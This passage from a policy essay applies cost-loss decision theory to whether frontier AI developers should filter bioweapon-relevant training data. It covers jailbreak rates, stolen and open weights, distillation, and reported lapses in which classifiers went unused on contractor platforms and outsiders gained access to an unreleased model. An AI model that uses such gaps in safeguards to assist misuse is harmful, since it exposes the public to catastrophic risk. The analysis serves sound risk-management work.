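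It is hard to estimate *a* from these cases. Scientists study enhanced viruses for legitimate reasons, and someone who asks for a guide may never enter a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that significant research with possible military uses has links to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls". It did not see its five cases as a sign of imminent attacks. The cases are better evidence that *r* is above zero than that serious attempts are common, and they include only the people Anthropic caught.

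In its August report, Anthropic estimated the risk that well-resourced groups would develop and use a novel weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave each group a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful group a 5% to 20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, on purpose or by accident. The combined estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are consistent with about ten such groups, since 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 is 1 in 20,000 and 10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 is 1 in 50.

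Even a company with full access to its own test results is therefore uncertain by a factor of 400. thezvi thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low, given how often dangerous materials have escaped by accident. These figures also cover the whole risk from such groups, so to calculate *L*, a developer would need to know how much of that risk comes from its own model.

### Closed, stolen and open weights

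The same model can produce very different losses depending on who controls its weights. The next table keeps the harm at $20 trillion and the value of unrestricted help at 2 percentage points, and its other figures are invented.

| Setting | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance of getting past safeguards | Share a filter prevents | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind classifiers, for eight months | 10% | 10% | 30% | $1.2 billion |
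| Stolen weights, if a theft happens | 10% | 100% | 10% | $4 billion |
| Open-weight release, over several years | 40% | 100% | 10% | $16 billion |

With a closed model, the developer can improve the classifiers, ban users or withdraw the model. None of these measures work against someone who steals the weights, because the classifiers are separate from the weights and run on the developer's computers. A 5% chance of theft would add $200 million to the expected loss from the closed model. The chance depends on who attempts the theft, and according to thezvi, Anthropic's security standard does not cover attacks by nation states, which could probably do the most with a stolen model.

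Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The only misuse of Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model in Anthropic's September report was distillation. Filtering could reduce this risk because a model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks.

An open-weight release gives everyone the same access to the weights that a thief would have, and the developer cannot take it back. In the table, the open model has a higher chance of a serious attempt because people can use it for years. Its filter is also assumed to prevent less of the harm, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. GovAI partly reversed the filter on Evo 2 in a weekend experiment that cost about $760. *L* is still much larger than for the closed model because the remaining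 harm is so great. In the example, *L* would fall below $1.2 billion only if a filter on the open model prevented less than 1% of that harm.

This reasoning is strongest for the first open model with a dangerous ability. Once a similar unfiltered model is public, an attacker can use it, so filtering the next model prevents very little misuse.

GovAI also recommends safeguards outside the model, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening could stop an attacker whatever model they used, so it would reduce *v* in all three settings. Such safeguards are among the few that a government can still strengthen after an open-weight model is released.

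### Eleven months without classifiers

A developer's mistake can also cause a closed model's safeguards to fail. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and that most could hold open-ended conversations.

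The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker of this kind could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

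Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people wrote on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served harmless or harmful purposes.

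This is reassuring about *a*, the chance of an attempt, at least among these contractors, though the review could have missed someone who disguised a dangerous project as ordinary research. It is much less reassuring about *r*, the chance of getting past the classifiers, which was 100% on these platforms for eleven months without the company knowing.

Clubic describes a second failure, in April 2026, in which contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, outside their assigned work. The access lasted for weeks and covered Mythos Preview for two of them. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider. After the classifier gap, the company wrote that similar problems were now more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low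 but not negligible".

### When filtering adds little

If classifiers and access controls work, filtering prevents little additional harm. Suppose the developer in the first example improves its safeguards until attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting past them. *L* then falls from $1.2 billion to $12 million, even though the model is as capable as before. Classifiers are also easier to adjust after release than filtering is. For a closed model, these are good reasons to spend additional money on classifiers before spending it on filtering.

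But the classifiers have to cover every route to the model. Suppose one attacker in twenty finds a route without classifiers, such as a contractor's account, while the other nineteen still have the 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall chance is then about 5.1%, and *L* rises from $12 million to about $610 million. Once classifiers are this good, almost all the remaining risk comes from the routes they don't cover. Filtering the training data would still work on those routes, because the model lacks the knowledge wherever it runs.

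Some evidence also casts doubt on the classifiers themselves. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards, though this was before Anthropic introduced Fable 5's much broader blocking. More recently, thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If the company's own searches miss jailbreaks that outsiders find, its estimate of *r* may be too low.

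Filters can also fail through carelessness. Anthropic meant to keep a set of published research transcripts about deceptive model behaviour out of its training data. thezvi quotes the company's admission that the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models and nobody noticed. A developer that sees a 10% chance of such a failure should lower *s* from 30% to 27%, which hardly changes *L*. But the failure would be much harder to repair than the lapse in Anthropic's classifiers, because the developer would already have an unfiltered model.

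## A decision rule from expected losses

Once a developer has estimated *p*, *K* and *L* for a planned run, the simplest way to decide whether to filter is to compare the expected loss with filtering to the expected loss without it.

### The trigger for one run

Filtering costs *K* whether or not the run would have crossed the threshold. Without filtering there is nothing to pay at the start, but there is a chance *p* of a crossing, which brings a loss of *L*. The expected loss is therefore *p* times *L*, and filtering is the cheaper choice when

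*pL* > *K*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the trigger, *p*\*, the probability above which the developer should filter:

*p*\* = *K* / *L*

The trigger is 10% if *L* is ten times *K*, and 1% if *L* is a hundred times *K*. With a 1% trigger, a developer whose three runs have a 2%, 15% and 60% chance of crossing the danger threshold should filter all of them.

The invented figures from the two previous sections show how much the trigger can vary. With a filtering cost *K* of $33 million and an avoidable loss *L* of $1.2 billion, the trigger is about 2.8%. If specialists lose ten times as much from the filter, *K* rises to $375 million and the trigger to 31%. If the developer improves its other safeguards until *L* falls to $12 million, *K* exceeds *L*, and filtering would not be justified even if the run were certain to cross the threshold. For an open-weight release with an *L* of $16 billion,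 a $33 million filter is worth its cost at any probability above 0.2%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and take account of how the developer releases the model. The same reasoning applies to the trigger, so a company that releases the weights of some models and keeps others on its own servers should not use one percentage for both.

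*L* leaves out the harm a filtered model would still do, because that harm is the same under either choice. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, for example, surveyed American farms and businesses and estimated their yearly weather losses at $12.7 billion, of which good warnings could have averted $5.3 billion. A farmer who divided the cost of protection by the total loss, rather than by the avoidable loss, would get a trigger less than half as high as it should be. A developer that divides *K* by the whole harm of a biological attack makes the same mistake and filters too readily.

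### Where the rule comes from

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. In it, somebody can pay *C* to protect against bad weather or risk losing *L*, and should protect when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the idea to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. Thompson credits the formal derivation to a 1955 paper that he wrote with Glenn Brier. Glahn (2004) counts that paper among the landmarks of the field, along with one that Thompson published alone in 1952.

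A. H. Murphy developed the model further, notably in *The Value of Climatological, Categorical and Probabilistic Forecasts in the Cost-Loss Ratio Situation* (1977). Richardson's *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000) applied it to ensemble forecasts. To produce an ensemble forecast, a weather centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and estimates a probability from the spread of results.

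Low triggers are common in practice. Richardson collects studies that give cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower has good reason to cover the crop at a 3% chance of rain because the crop is worth far more than the work of covering it. A developer could justify filtering at a 3% chance of crossing the danger threshold in the same way if its numbers for *K* and *L* were as good as the grower's.

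### Three policies over a hundred runs

The trigger determines whether to filter a single run. To choose a standing policy, a developer needs to know the policy's expected loss over many runs, which depends on how good the developer's forecasts are. Three quantities are enough. The base rate, π, is the share of runs that would cross the threshold if trained on unfiltered data. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of those runs for which the forecast triggers filtering. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of the remaining runs for which the forecast triggers filtering.

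A developer that never filters loses nothing to filtering, but a share π of its runs cross the danger threshold, and each of those causes a loss of *L*. The average loss per run is therefore π*L*.

A developer that always filters pays *K* on every run, so its average loss is simply *K*.

Under forecast-triggered filtering, there are three ways to lose. The developer pays *K* for the crossing runs it filters, which make up a share π*h* of all runs. It also pays *K* for its false alarms, a share (1 − π)*f*. And it bears *L* for the crossing runs it leaves unfiltered, a share π(1 − *h*). The average loss is

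π*hK* + (1 − π)*fK* + π(1 − *h*)*L*

Suppose a fifth of runs would cross the threshold, the forecast triggers filtering for 80% of those and 20% of the others, and *K* is 1, so that *L* is measured in multiples of the filtering cost. Out of 100 runs, 20 would cross and 80 would not. The developer filters 16 of the 20 and, by mistake, 16 of the 80. In total, it pays to filter 32 runs and fails to filter four that would cross.

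Compared with never filtering, the developer filters 32 more runs and prevents the avoidable loss in 16 of them. That is two filters for each loss prevented, so following the forecast is worthwhile only if *L* is above 2. Compared with filtering every run, the developer uses 68 fewer filters but misses four crossings, which is 17 filters saved for each missed crossing. If *L* is above 17, filtering every run has the lower average loss. The table gives the average loss per run on either side of these limits.

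| *L*, as a multiple of *K* | Never filter | Forecast-triggered filtering | Default filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.20** | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | **0.72** | 1.00 |
| 40 | 8.00 | 1.92 | **1.00** |

These limits agree with the rule for a single run. Of the 32 runs with an alarm, 16 (50%) would cross the threshold. Of the 68 runs without an alarm, four (about 5.9%) would cross. When *L* is 17, the trigger *K*/*L* is also about 5.9%. When *L* is higher, the trigger falls below that risk, so even runs without an alarm should be filtered and default filtering has the lower expected loss.

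### Why missed crossings decide it

Suppose better forecasting raises the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.95 without changing the false-alarm rate. The developer then filters 19 of the 20 runs that cross the threshold and the same 16 harmless ones. It filters 65 fewer runs than it would under default filtering but misses one crossing, so default filtering has the lower expected loss only if *L* is above 65.

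Removing false alarms helps far less. If the hit rate stays at 0.8 and the developer never filters a harmless run by mistake, it saves 84 filters and still misses four crossings, which moves the limit only from 17 to 21. The formula for the upper limit shows why:

*L* / *K* = 1 + (1 − π)(1 − *f*) / (π(1 − *h*))

Because the share of crossings missed, 1 − *h*, is in the denominator, halving it roughly doubles the limit, and the limit grows without bound as that share approaches zero. A low false-alarm rate, however, can only bring 1 − *f* a little closer to 1.

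A simpler reason is that a developer that filters every run already has every possible false alarm, so false alarms can never be a reason to prefer default filtering. They matter in the comparison with never filtering, where removing them all would lower the limit from 2 to 1.

Some safety policies would do badly on this measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for promising to halt development only after a model has passed its critical threshold, when the dangerous model would already exist. Used to trigger filtering, this rule would have no false alarms but also a hit rate of zero, so the losses would be the same as from never filtering.

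If *h* and *f* stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the range in which forecast-triggered filtering is the best policy narrows quickly as the base rate of crossings rises.

| Share of runs that would cross | Triggered filtering beats never filtering when *L*/*K* is above | Default filtering wins when *L*/*K* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75 | 77 |
| 20% | 2 | 17 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 5 |

A developer whose models are far below a threshold can therefore do well with a mediocre forecast. As its models approach the threshold, the case for filtering every run becomes stronger, even if its forecasters are just as skilled as before.

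A developer can also raise its hit rate without forecasting any better by lowering the trigger, but it will then have more false alarms. The increase depends on how much the forecast scores of crossing and non-crossing runs overlap. For example, a developer might start with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, with both sets of scores following bell curves of equal width. If it lowers its trigger until it filters 95% of crossing runs, it will also filter about 48% of non-crossing runs. Default filtering then has the lower expected loss when *L* is above about 42, compared with 65 for the better forecast.

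So the limit of 17 applies only to a developer with one particular alarm setting. Richardson showed that if the forecast probabilities are reliable, meaning that runs with a 10% forecast cross the threshold about one time in ten, the best trigger is the cost-loss ratio. A developer that uses this trigger does no worse on average than one that filters everything, because it leaves a corpus unfiltered only when the expected loss is smaller than *K*.

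The gain may be slight, however. With the same two bell curves and an *L* of 50, the right trigger is 2%. The developer would filter about 79 runs in 100 and miss one crossing in every 500 runs, for an average loss of 0.89 against 1 for default filtering. It would get this 11% reduction only if it could trust forecasts of 1% and tell them apart from forecasts of 3%. At high values of *L*, I think the argument for default filtering depends on how far anyone can trust very low forecasts.

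### What a forecast is worth

A forecast is worth the amount by which it reduces the developer's average loss per run. Without a forecast, the developer would filter either every run or none, whichever gives the lower average loss. In the main example, with an *L* of 10, the average loss is 1 when the developer filters every run and 0.72 when it follows the forecast, measured in units of the filtering cost. The forecast is therefore worth 0.28 of the filtering cost per run, or about $9 million if the filter costs $33 million.

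With a perfect forecast, the developer would pay for a filter only on the fifth of runs that cross the danger threshold. Its average loss would be 0.2 of the filtering cost, which makes a perfect forecast worth 0.8 of that cost, or about $26 million. The developer should spend no more than that on small trial models, expert panels or anything else whose only purpose is to guide this decision.

The imperfect forecast thus gives 35% of the benefit of a perfect one. Richardson shows that this percentage is highest, at *h* − *f*, for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. In the example, the two are equal when *L* is 5, and the forecast then gives 60% of the benefit of a perfect one. The percentage falls as the ratio moves above or below the base rate. For one set of five-day rain forecasts, users with a ratio near 0.3 received up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while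 those below 0.2 or above 0.6 received none.

An overall accuracy score can hide a forecast's value to some users. Richardson gives the example of heavy rain forecasts, where heavy rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts' Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate, was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect. Yet they could give users with very low cost-loss ratios about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. A developer with a low trigger should therefore be wary of dismissing a forecaster over a poor average score.

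*The Value of Information and Control*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, defines the value of information as the improvement it allows in later decisions. A forecast therefore has no value if the best action is the same whatever it predicts. Suppose *L* is 20 in the main example. Runs without an alarm still have a 5.9% chance of crossing, above the trigger of 5%, so the developer should filter them too. It doesn't need a forecast for this decision, though it may still want a warning so that it can prepare classifiers.

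According to the textbook, information never has negative value, because a person can always ignore it. But following a forecast blindly can do harm. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, found that forecasts had negative value for some users, who would have done better to take the same action every time. With an *L* of 20, a developer that always followed its alarm would lose 1.12 per run instead of 1.

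A developer can sometimes get more from a forecast without making it more accurate. Thompson estimated that American users of weather forecasts could cut their weather losses by up to $739 million a year, with $322 million of that coming from better decisions once they were told how uncertain each forecast was. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, also saw opportunities in how forecasters communicate what they know. How precise a forecast has to be also depends on the probability that triggers filtering. With a 5% trigger, even Anthropic's vague "substantial probability" would have been precise enough.

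### Unequal costs, several thresholds and linked runs

The formulas use the same *K* for every run, but filtering may cost more or less when a run would have crossed. Specialists lose more when the model is more capable, but a filter on a crossing run might also spare the developer a delay or broad blocking. Richardson gives a general version of the rule that allows for this. If *K*₀ is the cost for a run that would not cross and *K*₁ the cost for one that would, the trigger becomes

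*p*\* = *K*₀ / (*L* + *K*₀ − *K*₁)

With *K*₀ at 1 and *L* at 10, the simple trigger is 10%. It rises to 12.5% if the developer loses three times as much by filtering a crossing run, and falls to 8.3% if the developer gains 1 by filtering it. The simplification therefore matters little when *L* is much larger than *K*, but it could change the decision when *L* is only two or three times *K*.

Assuming a single threshold is a more serious simplification, because a developer may set several, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels for cyber. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) covers a similar problem with aircraft landings, which depend on several grades of cloud and visibility. Carter listed an expense for every combination of forecast and weather, then chose the action with the lowest expected expense.

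For filtering, this means multiplying the probability of each level by its avoidable loss and adding the results. Suppose a run has a 15% chance of reaching only a lower threshold, where *L* is 3, and a 2% chance of reaching a higher one, where *L* is 40. The expected loss is 0.15 × 3 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.25, which is more than the filtering cost of 1. A developer that counted only the higher threshold would get 0.8, and one that applied the lower threshold's loss to every crossing would get 0.17 × 3 = 0.51. Both would wrongly decide not to filter.

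Training runs are not independent either. If a developer uses the same method for every forecast, a wrong assumption about post-training could make the developer miss several crossings in a row. This does not change the average loss in the formulas, but it makes very bad sequences of runs more likely. One run can also change the stakes of the next, since *L* falls once a similar open model is public.

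False alarms can affect later decisions too. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model a public that pays less attention to warnings when the weather service issues them at low probabilities. In a simple version of their model, the service does best to warn only when the probability reaches about 58%, even if protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The British severe weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings. Managers who have watched several filtered models lose customers might likewise start to overrule the forecast. A developer could respond by raising its trigger, but it would be safer to commit in advance to following the trigger, a commitment that a weather service cannot make for the public.

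Averages are also less useful to a company that trains only a few frontier models a year. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warns that a trigger chosen from past performance may work less well if conditions change or the past sample was small. Both problems apply to frontier training. Carter describes users with little capital who protect more often than the long-run average would justify, because a short run of losses could ruin them. Society faces a similar risk from a catastrophe it could not easily recover from. If people regard such a loss as three times as bad as its money value, a trigger of 6% should fall to 2%.

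### Who pays for a missed crossing

The raisin grower owns the crop and also pays to cover it, but a developer bears little of the harm when a run crosses the danger threshold without being forecast to. If each user acts on "their own cost-loss ratio", as Richardson advises, the forecast probability that justifies filtering will be different for the developer than for society.

Suppose *L* is 20 times *K* for society as a whole, and the developer bears all of *K* but only part of *L*.

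| Share of *L* that the developer bears | Developer's trigger | Society's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2% | Never filters | 5% |

For a run with a 30% chance of crossing the danger threshold, society's expected loss from leaving it unfiltered is six times the cost of the filter. A developer that bears 10% of the loss expects to lose only 0.6 times the filter's cost, so it leaves the corpus unfiltered even though its forecast and arithmetic are correct.

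The gap also affects the choice of a standing policy. In the main example, default filtering is best for society when *L* is 20. For a developer that bears 9% of that loss, *L* is 1.8, which is below the lower limit of 2, so never filtering has the lowest expected loss. Forecast-triggered filtering would then be worse for the developer than never filtering, and riskier for everyone else than default filtering.

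The developer's trigger also depends on its share of *K*, the loss from filtering. If the developer bears 10% of *L*, its trigger is 50% when it bears all of *K* and 25% when scientists bear half. If it bore the same share of both, its trigger would match society's. Losing customers to an equally good rival raises the developer's trigger, because it adds to the developer's *K* but little to society's.

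Making developers liable for the damage would narrow the gap, but no company could pay for the worst disasters. If an attack caused $20 trillion in damage and the developer could pay $1 trillion before going bankrupt, it would bear at most 5% of the loss. With the earlier figures of $33 million for *K* and $1.2 billion for *L*, the developer's trigger would be 55%, compared with 2.8% for society. If filtering cost $67 million, the developer would never filter.

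A charge at the start of the run would avoid the problem of bankruptcy. A government or an insurer could charge any developer *p* × *L* to train on an unfiltered corpus. At a crossing probability of 10%, the charge would be $120 million, and the developer would rather pay $33 million for the filter. At 2%, the charge would be $24 million, and the developer would pay it and train on the full corpus. Both choices are right for society. But the developer would save $12 million for every percentage point taken off the forecast, so somebody else would have to make the forecast.

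## When the forecast itself cannot be trusted

An outside forecaster would have no reason to push *p* downwards, but may still be unable to give a single figure. Suppose the forecaster can only place the chance of a crossing between 2% and 30%. With *L* at $1.2 billion, the charge for training on unfiltered data could be anything from $24 million to $360 million. If filtering costs $33 million, the developer should pay the charge when *p* is below 2.75% and filter when it is higher, as it is across most of the forecaster's range.

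Whether a developer should filter when it doubts its forecast depends on which side of the threshold the forecast falls, what the developer still knows about *p*, and what it gives up by filtering.

### A wider error band

In an earlier example, a predicted score of 60, a threshold of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 gave a crossing probability of 2.3%. Suppose the forecaster then finds that errors are typically twice as large. The predicted score is still 60, but the threshold is now one standard deviation away instead of two, and *p* rises to 15.9%. If *K*/*L* is 0.1, the developer should filter a run that it would otherwise have left unfiltered.

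For a run with a predicted score of 90, the same discovery lowers *p* from 84% to 69%, because a larger error makes the model more likely to score below the threshold.

| Predicted score (threshold 80) | *p*, standard deviation 10 | *p*, standard deviation 20 | *p*, standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 84% | 69% | 63% |

A wider error band pulls *p* towards 50% from either side. This lowers *p* for the run with a predicted score of 90, but a developer with a 10% trigger still filters that run in every column. A developer with a very high trigger, such as one that would bear little of the harm, might not. With a 75% trigger, it filters the run when the forecast is good but not when the forecast is poor.

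Society's trigger is well below 50% whenever *L* is several times *K*. Larger forecast errors are then a reason to filter some runs that the developer expects to stay below the threshold, but they don't change the developer's other decisions.

The calculation becomes less believable as the band widens. With a predicted score of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, the bell curve gives a 9% chance of a score above 100, which is impossible on most tests. At that point *p* depends heavily on the shape of a curve that nobody has good reason to believe, so giving a range would be more honest.

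### Deciding with a range of probabilities

*Dark Speculation* (2025) applies two existing ideas about uncertainty to frontier AI. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. A more recent idea, radical uncertainty, covers situations in which people cannot even imagine all the relevant events. There is no agreed way to decide under such conditions, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of a decision method among the field's unsolved questions.

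The filtering decision closely resembles a medical one that Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. A doctor can either monitor a patient or treat the patient aggressively, and knows only a range for the probability of illness. In their simplest case, the treatment always neutralises the disease and has the same side effects whether or not the patient is ill. For filtering, *K* takes the place of the side effects and *L* takes the place of the harm that treatment prevents.

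With a range of 2% to 30%, the developer should not filter if *L* is less than 3.3 times *K*, because the trigger is then above 30%. The developer should filter if *L* is more than 50 times *K*, because the trigger is then below 2%. Between these limits, the decision depends on the rule.

Dominitz and Manski show that the expected-loss rule depends only on the average value of *p*, because the expected loss rises linearly with *p*. Two assumptions that sound neutral, but aren't based on evidence, give different averages. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 16%, and the developer should filter when *L* exceeds 6.25 times *K*. But a forecaster might instead consider every doubling equally likely, so that *p* is as likely to be between 2% and 4% as between 15% and 30%. The average is then about 10%, and the developer should filter only when *L* exceeds 9.7 times *K*.

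A developer can avoid choosing an average by using the worst-case probability, 30%, and filtering when *L* exceeds 3.3 times *K*. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts this rule, Γ-maximin, among the formal versions of precaution. The rule gives no weight to the possibility that *p* is only 2%, in which case filtering may be far out of proportion to the danger.

Minimax regret takes both ends of the range into account. Regret is the extra expected loss from a choice, compared with the best choice for someone who knew the true *p*. A developer that filters has most to regret if *p* is really 2%, when its regret is *K* − 0.02*L*. One that does not filter has most to regret if *p* is 30%, when its regret is 0.30*L* − *K*. The rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible, so the developer filters when

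0.30*L* − *K* > *K* − 0.02*L*

which simplifies to *L* > 6.25*K*. When *L* is ten times *K*, for example, the largest regret is 0.8*K* with filtering and 2*K* without it, so the developer should filter. This limit matches the expected-loss rule with an average of 16%, because minimax regret compares the trigger with the midpoint of the range. It gets there without any claim about which values are more likely.

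If the forecaster knows nothing about *p*, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the midpoint is 50% and the developer should filter when *L* exceeds 2*K*. The limit is also 2*K* if the developer measures regret against the actual outcome rather than the true probability, because filtering a harmless run then brings a regret of *K* and missing a crossing brings a regret of *L* − *K*.

| Rule | What it assumes about *p* | Filter when *L* exceeds |
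|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Every value from 2% to 30% is equally likely | 6.25*K* |
| Expected loss | Every doubling from 2% to 30% is equally likely | 9.7*K* |
| Worst-case probability | The value is 30% | 3.3*K* |
| Minimax regret | The value is somewhere from 2% to 30% | 6.25*K* |
| Minimax regret | Nothing | 2*K* |

The 2*K* rule suits a developer with no usable forecast, but it is wasteful for one who knows more. Suppose specialists lose so much that *K* is $375 million, while *L* is still $1.2 billion. *L* is then 3.2 times *K*, so a developer following the rule would filter. But if the developer knows that *p* is at most 30%, the expected loss from leaving the corpus unfiltered is at most $360 million, which is less than the filter costs.

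Minimax regret is a reasonable default when the range is defensible, but whoever sets the top of the range has a lot of influence over the result. Raising the top from 30% to 60% cuts the limit from 6.25*K* to about 3.2*K*, while lowering the bottom from 2% to zero raises the limit only to 6.7*K*.

The problem is worse when *L* is uncertain too. Suppose a filter might prevent nothing, or might prevent a loss of up to 20 times *K*. The largest regret from filtering is *K*, and the largest from not filtering is 0.30 × 20*K* − *K*, or 5*K*, so the rule recommends filtering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke consider it a strength of the rule that it can recommend a precaution that may not work. But varying one factor in the earlier estimate of *L* over its plausible range gave values from $6 million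 to $60 billion. With a range that wide, the highest estimate determines the result, and the rule recommends almost any filter.

Dominitz and Manski propose multiplying each regret by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how seriously the decision-maker takes the possibility behind it. In the example where *L* is ten times *K*, a developer that considers only the two ends of the range might give the 2% case full weight and the 30% case a weight of 0.3. The weighted regrets are then 0.8*K* with filtering and 0.6*K* without it, so the developer no longer filters. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to one, but somebody still has to choose them, and the economists have yet to study how people would do so in practice.

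### What a precautionary principle would require

Many people would say that no developer should risk a catastrophe. Governments have written similar ideas into environmental policy. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration does not specify how serious or how plausible a threat must be.

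The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a more precise version. He uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when four conditions hold. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

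A developer whose forecast ranges from 2% to 30% is close to having no reliable probabilities, and a pandemic is clearly unacceptable. But the threat must also be realistic, which excludes runs with no serious prospect of crossing the threshold, so Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle does not support filtering every large run whatever the forecast. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a precautionary principle for climate decisions, observes that everyone working on the subject seems to accept this requirement of realism. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy in biology, because a broad filter may hold back medical research that people value highly, though a narrow filter comes closer to satisfying it.

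Maximin can also give strange results when a precaution might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might not work, and it would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17, so maximin favours doing nothing, whose worst outcome is −12. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

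Filtering can fail in the same way. If someone caused a pandemic with the help of a filtered model, society would bear *K* as well as the pandemic. Strict maximin therefore favours leaving the corpus unfiltered. It favours filtering only if the developer counts just the harm that a filter would prevent, and then it does so whenever *L* exceeds *K*, however small *p* is.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein restricts the precautionary principle to catastrophes. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians unjustifiably delay precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future. These are good reasons to calculate *pL* properly and act on the result, which the ordinary trigger already requires. Sunstein also relies on the distinction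 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not, and only this argument calls for a different rule.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, sets out a template for the precautionary principle: if a threat meets a stated harm condition, and the evidence for it meets a stated knowledge condition, then people should take a stated precaution. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that these parts must also be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency means choosing cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

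The developer of a closed model may decide against filtering its training data on efficiency grounds if classifiers alone reduce the risk to the level the developer has chosen. That reasoning does not apply if some people could use the model without the classifiers.

### The medicine that a filter might delay

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it condemns every option. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticizes strong versions that require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He calls them "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Leaving virology in the training corpus may help someone start a pandemic, removing it may delay a vaccine that would have stopped one, and a partial filter carries some of both risks.

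Even a small delay to medical research could cancel out the filter's benefit. In the earlier example of a closed model, filtering a run that crosses the threshold lowers the chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.10 × 0.002 × 0.30, or 0.006%. If the run has a 16% chance of crossing, the reduction is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a natural pandemic of the same size has a 1% chance of occurring each year, or about 0.67% over the eight months that the model is in use. If the filter slowed medical research enough to raise that chance by one part in 700, it would add as much risk as it removed.

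One model may well have a smaller effect than that, particularly if researchers can use a rival's model instead. But nobody has measured what specialists would lose if a frontier model's training data were filtered, so the objection cannot be dismissed.

Supporters of precaution reply that Sunstein criticised a version of the principle that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall points out that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics call excessive precaution. Many had led to no regulation, and the regulation that did follow was mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on saccharin in the United States. This history is less reassuring about filtering, because false alarms there leave so little evidence that historians would struggle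 to count them.

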